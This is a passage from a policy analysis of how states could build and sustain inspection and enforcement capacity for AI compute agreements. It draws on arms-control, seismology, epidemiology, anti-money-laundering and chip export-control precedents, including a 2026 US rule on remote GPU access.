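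| Time taken | Under 7 months from signing to inspections | About 6 years to a model protocol, longer for states to accept it | 6½ years of talks |
| Cost and staff | About 200 people and $40 million in fiscal 1989 | No real budget growth until 2003 | Three support staff from 2006 |
| Findings | Destruction of declared missiles; missed the SS-23s abroad | South Korea's undeclared experiments | None |

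### Did the capacity come first?

The United States created its missile inspectorate seven weeks after the treaty. The inspectorate could grow so quickly because the armed services already employed suitable people and the treaty specified detailed inspection procedures. The IAEA had an inspectorate for decades before states gave it wider powers, which they did only after an embarrassing failure. The biological weapons negotiators had neither an inspectorate nor an inspection method that both sides trusted.

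States can therefore set up an inspection organisation after they reach an agreement, but the expertise and methods probably have to exist beforehand. Three cases are not enough to establish this, and biological weapons would have been hard to inspect under any arrangement. Still, the cases suggest that a government could prepare for an AI treaty by developing a safe way to inspect a data center, even without an inspectorate.

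An existing inspectorate can make later agreements easier to carry out. The On-Site Inspection Agency went on to handle treaties on strategic missiles, conventional forces and nuclear tests. *Poking and prying for peace*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, suggested that this growing workload might make the agency immune from budget cuts.

The INF Treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, partly because longer access would have exposed more secrets, and they ended in 2001. By 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, each side had to rely on its own intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

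### Easy promises and good compliance

For most of those 13 years, inspectors largely confirmed what the two sides had declared. Scholars have often found that states comply well with treaties, and in the early 1990s some inferred from this that punishment hardly matters. They thought that when governments break their commitments, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous or because they lack the means to comply.

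Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object that governments choose which treaties to sign. They give the example of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts few wrong notes at the next concerts and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, a treaty is easy to obey if it only requires what states would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

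In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country threatens to retaliate against a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts offer a larger gain from cheating, so they require the threat of longer retaliation. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Inspectors can tell a government that its rival has cheated, but the treaty will not hold unless the government is also prepared to retaliate.

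A treaty's depth is hard to measure, because nobody knows what states would have done without the treaty, and Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates are crude. The INF Treaty was fairly deep by any reasonable estimate, since the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Compliance with the Additional Protocol is less informative, because many of the states that accepted it never wanted nuclear weapons. Governments would also comply with an AI agreement that required them to report only what satellite images and company announcements already show, but their compliance wouldn't show that the agreement had changed their behavior.

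A shallow agreement can be useful if it funds capacity that a deeper one will need. But Downs and colleagues' argument implies that states' compliance with the shallow agreement does not prove that the deeper one would work.

### What inspectors would learn in a data center

Inspectors who counted the chips in a rival's data center would learn how much computing power it had and roughly how soon the rival could train a better model. To find out what the chips were doing, they might ask for the training code or the model's weights, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. The data center might also run software for banks, hospitals or the armed forces, and a saboteur could use details of its floor plan and power supply. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a data center's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

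Of the eight AI treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and six allow challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects a violation. Only four include cryptographic proof of training, a method meant to show what a developer ran without revealing the model. They assess technical feasibility but not whether states would accept the intrusion, which is the harder question according to Coe and Vaynman's theory.

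The UN board describes several ways for inspections to reveal less. One is confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips. The two sides agree on a program that tests a model and reports only the result, so the developer does not see the test questions and the evaluator does not see the model. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a state. Tamper-detecting meters added to existing chips could record their power use and communications. They would reveal little about the model, but they could not show what the chips were computing. The rivals could also jointly build and guard a neutral data center and run sensitive checks there.

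The meters are the closest equivalent to the sensor at Votkinsk, but their task is harder because a permitted training run and a forbidden one may differ only in length or data, whereas SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were physically different.

More informative devices are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and software can access them, so a state could probably falsify the figures. The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain one. The total would be five and a half to eight years, whereas the American missile inspectorate took less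 than seven months to set up.

Ansari suggests a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether a state has broken them, and the same principle could apply to AI chips. This would shorten the technical work, provided the other side treats a broken seal as a violation and is willing to act on it.

Until such devices exist, the most practical agreements would probably cover things that states can see for themselves. A limit on very large new data centers would resemble the naval treaties because these sites, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide. But it would also restrict civilian AI, and it would not control what existing sites were training. If AI developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computing power, the limit would lose its value, just as limits on battleships did little to restrain air power.

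### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have not yet negotiated over inspections. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a promise that neither side can easily check.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*'s *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The announced steps provide for communication and further talks but include no commitment to verification.

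An incident channel avoids the conflict between transparency and security because each government decides what to tell the other. It is also shallow, as Downs and colleagues use the term, so regular messages would be weak evidence that either side would accept limits. But a channel can later become part of a more demanding agreement. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notifications and lower the risk of accidental war. Three months later they signed the INF Treaty, and the centers carried its official messages, including notices of inspections.

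## Does it help if the capacity has other uses?

A government that doubts it will ever face an AI crisis may still pay for inspectors who do other useful work in the meantime. Enforcement capacity that also serves another purpose is called dual-use capacity. This differs from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses and often makes arms control harder.

A second use spreads the cost over two budgets, keeps staff in practice between crises, and brings in people who may defend the capacity when its original supporters lose interest.

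### Two purposes, one registry

Suppose a country is considering a registry of AI chips, with servers that check where the chips are and engineers to run the system. These shared parts would cost 80 a year. A compute regulator would need another 15 for investigators. Customs officers and police, who would use the registry to catch smugglers and thieves, would need another 10.

| Purpose | Value per year | Cost per year | Worth paying for? |
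|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rules only | 70 | 95 | No |
| Smuggling and theft only | 60 | 90 | No |
| Both | 130 | 105 | Yes |

The gain comes entirely from paying only once for the parts that both purposes share. If they shared nothing, the two purposes would cost 185 together, far more than they are worth. A joint budget is justified only if at least 55 of that cost is for things both purposes use.

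In the earlier example based on Besley and Persson's model, an AI inspectorate that was useful only in a crisis returned 0.5 for each unit of cost. It would break even if its staff did other work worth about 0.63 in quiet times. Other work also gives the next government a reason to keep the staff. A governing party that expected its opponents to neglect the inspectorate valued it at 0.75. A further use worth 0.3 to both parties would raise this to 1.05.

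The agencies would still have to split the cost. Both are better off if the regulator pays between 45 and 70 of the 105, but each would prefer the other to pay more. If one agency pays for everything in an urgent year, the other gets used to free access and has no budget ready when the first pulls out.

### Seismographs for bombs and earthquakes

This happened to the seismographs that the United States installed to detect nuclear tests. In 1958 the country began negotiating a test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union, but seismologists could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. A panel appointed by the president's science adviser proposed a research programme, Vela Uniform. Before the programme, seismology depended mainly on a few dedicated people with very little money, according to *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, published by National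 Academies Press.

The Defense Department started the programme in September 1959 through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next, according to Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961). The department's seismology spending before 1970 was $202 million, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

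Less than 5% of that sum paid for the seismograph network that did the most for earthquake science. National Academies Press' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* puts Vela Uniform's contribution to the network at about $9 million. American institutions added more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million. The network had 123 stations around the world, mostly at institutions already interested in seismology. Every station's instruments responded to ground movement in the same way, so scientists could compare records from any two stations.

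Seismologists routinely located three to five times as many earthquakes as before, and three to five times as precisely. Researchers could also work out which way the rock had slipped from the pattern of waves, and inconsistencies in these results fell from about 20% to less than 1%. They found that rock along fractures in the ocean floor moved in the opposite direction to what was conventionally thought, which was important evidence for plate tectonics. The military purpose did not suffer, and by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963.

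The Defense Department then stopped funding the network. Filson and Shedlock (2001), in *Report of the Review of the Global Seismograph Network Program*, explain that ARPA's policy was to develop scientific capabilities, but not necessarily maintain them. From 1967, the network needed less than $1 million a year from other sources. The National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $283,500 a year, and other agencies and local institutions covered part of the rest. When the US Geological Survey (USGS) asked for money, the Interior Department deleted the request one year and the White House budget office did so the next. By 1977, three quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit from a technician.

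In 1977 the National Research Council's *Global Earthquake Monitoring, Its Uses, Potentials, and Support Requirements* reported that the United States still had no stable programme to support seismic networks. Its panel wanted at least $860,000 a year. Another chapter, from National Academies Press, listed industries that benefited from seismology, including oil, nuclear power, construction and insurance, and suggested telling industry leaders about these benefits to win their support. The network had many users, but few had organised to pay or lobby for it, as Olson would have predicted.

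The network's value for earthquake safety eventually saved it. The USGS took over its maintenance in 1978 under a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards. In the mid-1980s, university scientists formed a consortium to replace the ageing stations with a new network, which now has about 120. According to Filson and Shedlock, Congress first voted money specifically for long-term operations in 1998, 31 years after the Defense Department had begun to withdraw. It provided $3.8 million after intense lobbying by the consortium and USGS officials.

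The civilian network now helps with the original military task. When the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, NSF's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996) announced that some of the network's stations would help verify it. Seismologists still cite this military use when they ask for money. The Seismological Society of America's *Protecting Lives, Infrastructure and Country* (2025), for example, appeals to Congress on grounds of national defence.

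But an earthquake network is not enough to monitor nuclear explosions. A scientist quoted in DVIDS's *Defense Nuclear Monitoring System Helps in Disasters* explains that the USGS looks for large earthquakes and may put stations near cities, where the ground vibrates. The military has to detect very small explosions, so it runs its own more sensitive system. If earthquake scientists had designed the only network, it might have missed the explosions that mattered most for a treaty.

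### Disease detectives

The Epidemic Intelligence Service was more secure, probably because one agency employed its staff for both purposes. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded it in 1951, when the Korean War had raised fears of biological attack. He and a colleague presented it to public health officials that October in a paper titled *Biological Warfare Defense* (Langmuir and Andrews, 1952). The first class had 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, according to CDC's *Timeline*. The military draft helped recruitment because doctors could serve in the programme instead of the armed forces.

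No attack came, so the officers investigated ordinary outbreaks. In 1955 they traced 260 cases of polio to unsafe vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California. Investigations like this trained officers to interview patients, find a common source and work with local officials, skills they would need after an attack. The investigations also gave state health departments a reason to value the programme in peacetime.

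The service still takes 50 to 80 officers a year and trains them for two years, according to an article reposted on WordDisk. In February 2001, the CDC marked the service's fiftieth anniversary and recalled that it began as an early-warning system against biological warfare (CDC 2001). That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the service's officers helped to investigate. Few governments would have kept such a team for fifty years if it had no other work.

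Investigating ordinary outbreaks is imperfect training for investigating deliberate ones. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Public health investigators did not conclude that the contamination was deliberate. Criminal investigators established that about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers. People who spend their time on accidents may not look for an opponent trying to mislead them.

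### The inspectors in Iraq

The seismograph stations and the disease detectives helped the places that let them in, but in Iraq the other use of inspections helped Iraq's enemies. The UN Security Council created a special commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had little money, so it borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. These governments had the experts and equipment it needed, but they also had their own reasons to want information about Iraq's armed forces.

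Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, and from 1996 the inspectors used borrowed listening devices to follow the people moving them. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had also hidden its own devices in the commission's remote monitoring equipment and listened to Iraqi military communications without telling the commission.

The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, after Iraq stopped cooperating that October and just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The targets included units that guarded Saddam Hussein, and this supported Iraq's claim that inspections helped prepare attacks. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

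The spying explains at most part of this. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, long before the eavesdropping began, and the full story of the spying came out only after the inspectors had left. But the spying discredited the commission among governments that might otherwise have pressed Iraq to readmit it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body, which employed its inspectors directly and drew its budget from Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return.

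Distrust of this kind can cancel the economic gain from sharing. Suppose an AI inspectorate's other work is worth 0.7 in quiet times, which raises its total value to 1.06, enough to justify the cost. If companies fear that work and hide their records, making the inspectorate a fifth less useful in a crisis, its total value falls to 0.96 and the government should not build it.

### What else could a chip tracker do?

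Cloud companies already collect some of the information a compute regulator needs. Ansari notes that they record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, to send bills, improve their services and detect fraud. The regulator would need access to these records but would not have to pay for collecting them. The records do not cover companies that own their data centers, or a customer who divides a training run among several providers.

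Tracking the chips themselves could help more people. Customs officers could check whether an exported chip had reached the declared country, police could look for stolen chips, and owners could find idle or overheating equipment. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets owners monitor their chips, including which site each group belongs to.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates of under $1 million for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of reference servers. At the earlier price of about $31,000 for an H100, preventing the theft of 400 chips a year would pay for even the most expensive version. This calculation leaves out audits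 and staff. It also counts only theft, because Nvidia has already been paid for any chip that a buyer smuggles into China and so loses nothing directly.

Foreign customers have reason to worry about the same features. A location signal reveals to another government where a country keeps its computing power. Records of how heavily the chips are used would show competitors how fast a developer is working. A channel for software updates might let someone switch the chips off from abroad, and any connection to an outside server gives hackers another way in.

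In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only weeks earlier.

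China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the summons is weak evidence of how much its officials feared a backdoor. They could easily raise the objection because American politicians were openly discussing such features. CSIS expects tracking to also drive other customers towards suppliers in Europe and Israel. That seems exaggerated for the next few years, since few companies can make comparable chips. It is more plausible for countries that already want to depend less on the United States. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly over worries about American control of its software.

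CSIS also compares the bill with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device for which the US government would have held the keys. Foreign companies advertised that their products did not contain it. The comparison is loose, because the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages, while a location check reveals only where a chip is. Customers who cannot examine the chip themselves may not make that distinction.

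### When the other use takes over

Other users of the capacity are most likely to crowd out enforcement when they pay the running costs, because they will want to set the priorities. If customs duties fund a chip registry, officials will probably focus on the border crossings where they collect the most money. A compute regulator would rather look for a single hidden cluster, even though finding it may raise no money.

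Equipment designed for honest users is also easy to deceive. A data center owner has no reason to falsify figures it wants for its own use, so it won't pay for tamper-resistant meters. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise AI training from power use and other signals was right 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. The regulator would have to pay to make such tools hard to deceive, because commercial demand would only fund versions that work on honest users.

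The conflict is sharper when an agency also promotes the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two functions in response to critics who thought promotion had weakened safety. BIS belongs to a department that also promotes American exports, and CAISI's mandate includes American competitiveness. An agency with both roles may keep the industry's support by enforcing the rules less strictly, and its budget would then be a poor measure of its capacity to enforce them.

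A government can reduce this risk by reserving some staff and money for enforcement and testing the staff regularly, for example with a mock undeclared training run. This gives up part of the saving. In the registry example, the joint project was worth 25 more than it cost, so the government could spend up to 25 on separate staff before the project stopped being worthwhile.

### Limits that opponents would believe

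Companies and opposition parties are more likely to accept chip tracking if the law restricts who may use the data. The law could list the permitted purposes, punish officials who share records with anyone not allowed to use them, and require officials to delete old records. It could also forbid remote shutdown without a court order. CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and rules out features that disable a chip without due process.

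Such limits have held only partly for American tax records. In 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use the IRS against his opponents, Congress made tax returns confidential, with criminal penalties for officials who disclosed them. In April 2025 the IRS relied on one of the law's exceptions, for criminal investigations, when it agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people they wanted to deport. A federal judge blocked the arrangement that November, but the agency had already handed over tens of thousands of addresses. A company deciding whether to trust a chip registry would have to consider how a later government might use any exceptions to the registry's confidentiality rules.

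Collecting less information gives stronger protection, because no future government can misuse records that do not exist. A location check could report only whether a chip is in a permitted country, not its address. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The companies would not look at the customer's data or code.

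But the police need an address to recover a stolen chip, and an owner needs detailed readings to manage a fleet. If the registry collects only what its opponents will tolerate, it may lose the uses that justified its cost. To avoid this, the owner could keep the detailed data, release them after a theft, and send the government only the answer to the question the law allows it to ask.

Legal limits reassure a foreign government less, because it cannot rely on American courts to enforce them. The seismograph network avoided this problem because its data were unclassified and the host institutions could use them too. The nearest equivalent for chips would be to let customers inspect the tracking software. Nvidia said it would publish the code for the part of its fleet software that customers install. A Chinese engineer could use that code to check what the program sends, but not whether the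 chip contains an undisclosed circuit.

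## Can outside pressure make a state build enforcement capacity?

Many of the chips subject to American export controls go to countries that had no part in writing the controls. Some are transit countries, where traders buy servers and ship them on, and others are hosting countries, where the servers stay in data centers and customers abroad rent them over the internet.

Singapore is mainly a transit country for chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that a large portion of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enters the country, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. The news aggregator HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* puts Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue at 22% and the share of chips used there at 1%. Malaysia mainly hosts data centers, and has attracted nearly $100 billion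 of investment in them since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

Part of this growth came from the controls themselves. Companies headquartered in China could no longer buy the best chips, but they apparently could legally rent them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

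These countries would lose business by enforcing the rules, while the main benefit, keeping computing power from China's armed forces, goes mostly to the United States and its allies. In Besley and Persson's model, this means the common need has a low value at home, so an outsider has to give them another reason to invest in enforcement.

Suppose data centers earn a hosting country 100 a year, of which 20 comes from customers that strict enforcement would drive away, and inspectors cost 2. If the country enforces the rules and keeps its access to chips, it earns 78. If it does not enforce them, it earns 100, or nothing if the supplier cuts it off. Enforcement therefore pays only if a country that does not enforce has more than a 22% chance of being cut off. If a country that does enforce still has a 10% chance of being cut off, that threshold rises to 30%. A country has no reason to hire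 inspectors if the supplier is just as likely to cut it off when it enforces the rules as when it does not.

### A duty without a penalty

The UN Security Council faced a similar problem in 2004. The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to passing on nuclear technology, and a factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for his network. That April, the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. States must control the export, transit and re-export of related goods, check who will use them, and punish violations. A committee reviews states' reports and matches requests for help with offers. The resolution sets no automatic penalty for a state that does little to comply.

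States may neglect export controls because they gain nothing from them, or because they lack the lawyers, licensing officers and customs staff to run them. In *Complying by Denying*, Stinnett, Early and colleagues (2011) tested both explanations and found that states' resources explained the differences in their export controls better than their interests did.

This supports technical aid, but capacity is hard to separate from interest, since a state has capable officials partly because an earlier government wanted them. Interest probably matters more for chips than it did for centrifuge parts, because few governments earn much from selling weapons materials, while data centers are a large and growing industry.

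Malaysia's own history also suggests that a duty alone is not enough to make a state act. Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act, the country's first comprehensive export control law, in April 2010, six years after the resolution and just before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended President Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington. The drafting must have started well before he was invited, but the American summit set the deadline.

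### A public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors grade each country, and it publishes the names of those with serious deficiencies, but it cannot fine anyone. A country on its "grey list" agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and assessors visit the country before FATF takes it off the list. FATF also keeps a shorter "black list" of countries and asks its members to take measures against them.

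In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that countries listed by FATF were more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in the way FATF prescribes. She argued that much of the pressure came from banks and investors, which treat a listing as information about risk and become warier of the country.

FATF did not choose its targets at random, so the listed countries may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reform. But under its procedures at the time, a country came up for review if it failed at least 10 of the 16 most important recommendations, which left FATF less room to pick countries that were about to reform anyway.

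Using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The size of the effect is uncertain, because other researchers have found little or no effect on banking flows. But a finance minister who expects even a fraction of that loss has a strong reason to act.

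Thailand built enforcement capacity under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF put Thailand on its list of countries with weak controls in 2010 and issued a sharper warning in February 2012. Thailand brought in a law on terrorist financing a year later, and FATF took it off the list in June 2013.

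### Laws that change little

Passing a law is the easiest way for a state to relieve outside pressure, because a new law is the easiest response for outsiders to see. FATF reported in its own 2022 review that 76% of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that results lagged far behind. About half of the countries it had assessed had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively.

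Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested one such rule in *Global Shell Games*. International standards require firms that set up companies for clients to identify those clients. Posing as consultants, the researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all.

Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Rich countries had pressed the havens hard for years while neglecting the same standard at home. Outside pressure may therefore have changed what firms in the havens did as well as what the law required of them, although the experiment did not test why the havens performed better.

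For AI chips, a test of this kind would send someone posing as a Chinese customer to a Malaysian data center to see whether anyone asks who owns the customer's company. This would reveal much more about enforcement than counting statutes would.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore has its own export control law but does not enforce other countries' controls. Its prosecutors used fraud law instead, which meant they did not need an export offence. In February 2025, after police and customs officers raided 22 locations, they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would go. The case involved about $390 million of servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips and went on to Malaysia.

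Singapore needed evidence from abroad. Its home ministry complained that American agencies had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the US server maker Super Micro, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The article also mentions Singapore's separate investigation of Megaspeed. Singapore can afford investigators, so a supplier's records would have been more useful in these cases than more pressure.

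According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, Malaysia began by requiring a Strategic Trade Permit, from 14 July 2025, for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of US origin. The trade ministry used a catch-all clause in the 2010 Act, which Malaysia had passed with nuclear smuggling in mind, so it could respond to chip smuggling without new legislation. American officials were reportedly drafting restrictions on Malaysia at the time.

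The permit covers chips that leave the country, but does not show who uses the ones that stay. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that the chip disclosure would cover only chips under US export controls, and that the government expected to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted in the article pointed out that nobody had required operators to disclose those details, and that a company that only rents out the building may not know who uses the machines.

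Malaysia also pledged to tell operators not to serve companies blacklisted by the United States, and its second finance minister said the government was "tightening up controls" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that customs and enforcement agencies would help review past chip shipments for illegal re-exports. Malaysia is thus acquiring permits and reporting duties first, neither of which adds inspectors who can tell whether a declaration is true.

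The Business Times opinion article *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes earlier enforcement in Singapore and its neighbours as "relatively inconsistent" because it relied on companies to manage their own compliance. It says American concern about illegal transshipment prompted stricter customs checks across the region, although the laws had existed for years.

### The American rule of November 2026

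The United States greatly increased the pressure on 15 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access to GPUs. Interim final rules take effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export control.

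The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two new controls that matter most for hosting countries. The restricted customers are companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

| | Rented computing power | Five named countries |
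|---|---|---|
| Needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere that gives restricted customers more than a set amount of computing power | Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries |
| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Recipients with a US headquarters or US parent company, if the supplier reports the transactions |
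| Existing business | Data centers already serving restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence | Qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive |

The threshold for rented computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, these chips would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than a year to reach 10^25. The control therefore applies to sites far smaller than those satellite images reliably reveal.

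Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit if the data centers share their workloads. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control also covers access through an intermediary, and chips already installed if the operator later rents them to restricted customers. Companies do much of the checking, because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data center checks its customers and their owners. If the data center will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

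Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask about their customers' customers. It also reports that suppliers who use the exception for US companies must file monthly reports.

The rule also has three less central provisions. It tightens chip factories' checks on their customers and formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

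The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS called training models for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, a much narrower position than a general ban. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already barred such rentals. If a court disagrees, hosting countries will have adapted to a rule that no longer binds their data centers.

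Under the rule, BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS will weigh the effectiveness of a country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement when it reviews licence applications, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A government that builds enforcement capacity could therefore win easier access to chips for its companies. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) observes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five, which makes it harder for a government to know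 what to fix.

### The first responses

Wong said Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies and on how they deploy chips, but repeated that it was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. The two governments agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "trusted access", according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December, two weeks after BIS had put Singapore on a list of diversion risks, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said Washington wanted the country to shape the standard for trusted data centers, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

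Malaysia promised compliance but disputed the accusation. Johari said he would notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington explained its requirements, and that he had seen no proof of illegal re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Officials would check the customs manifests. The lack of proof is less reassuring than it sounds because his ministry had not been collecting the customer data that might have revealed a problem with rented chips.

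Indonesia was the most reserved. Its government said it was reviewing the measure, consulting industry and open to technical talks, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. A researcher quoted there wanted the government to consult businesses first and to examine import data to find out how many AI chips the country imports and which data centers use them.

These responses came in the first weeks, and governments can easily promise cooperation. The stakes are moderate. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case it considered.

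### Which kind of pressure would last?

Technical aid helps a government that wants to enforce a rule but does not know how. The US State Department has long trained foreign licensing and customs officers through its Export Control and Related Border Security programme. Similar training could teach Malaysian officials to check a data center's customer records or recognise a mislabelled server. But it would have little effect if their government cared more about keeping the data centers' customers than about enforcing the rule.

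A public list would put pressure on that government if investors believed it. FATF's lists are credible because many countries take part in the assessments and the tests are public. No comparable body exists for chips. The United States wrote its list alone, exempted its own companies and sells the restricted product, so other governments can easily dismiss the list as trade policy. Financiers may take it seriously anyway. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* warned that "the financing waits" if a borrower cannot tell a lender when the chips will arrive.

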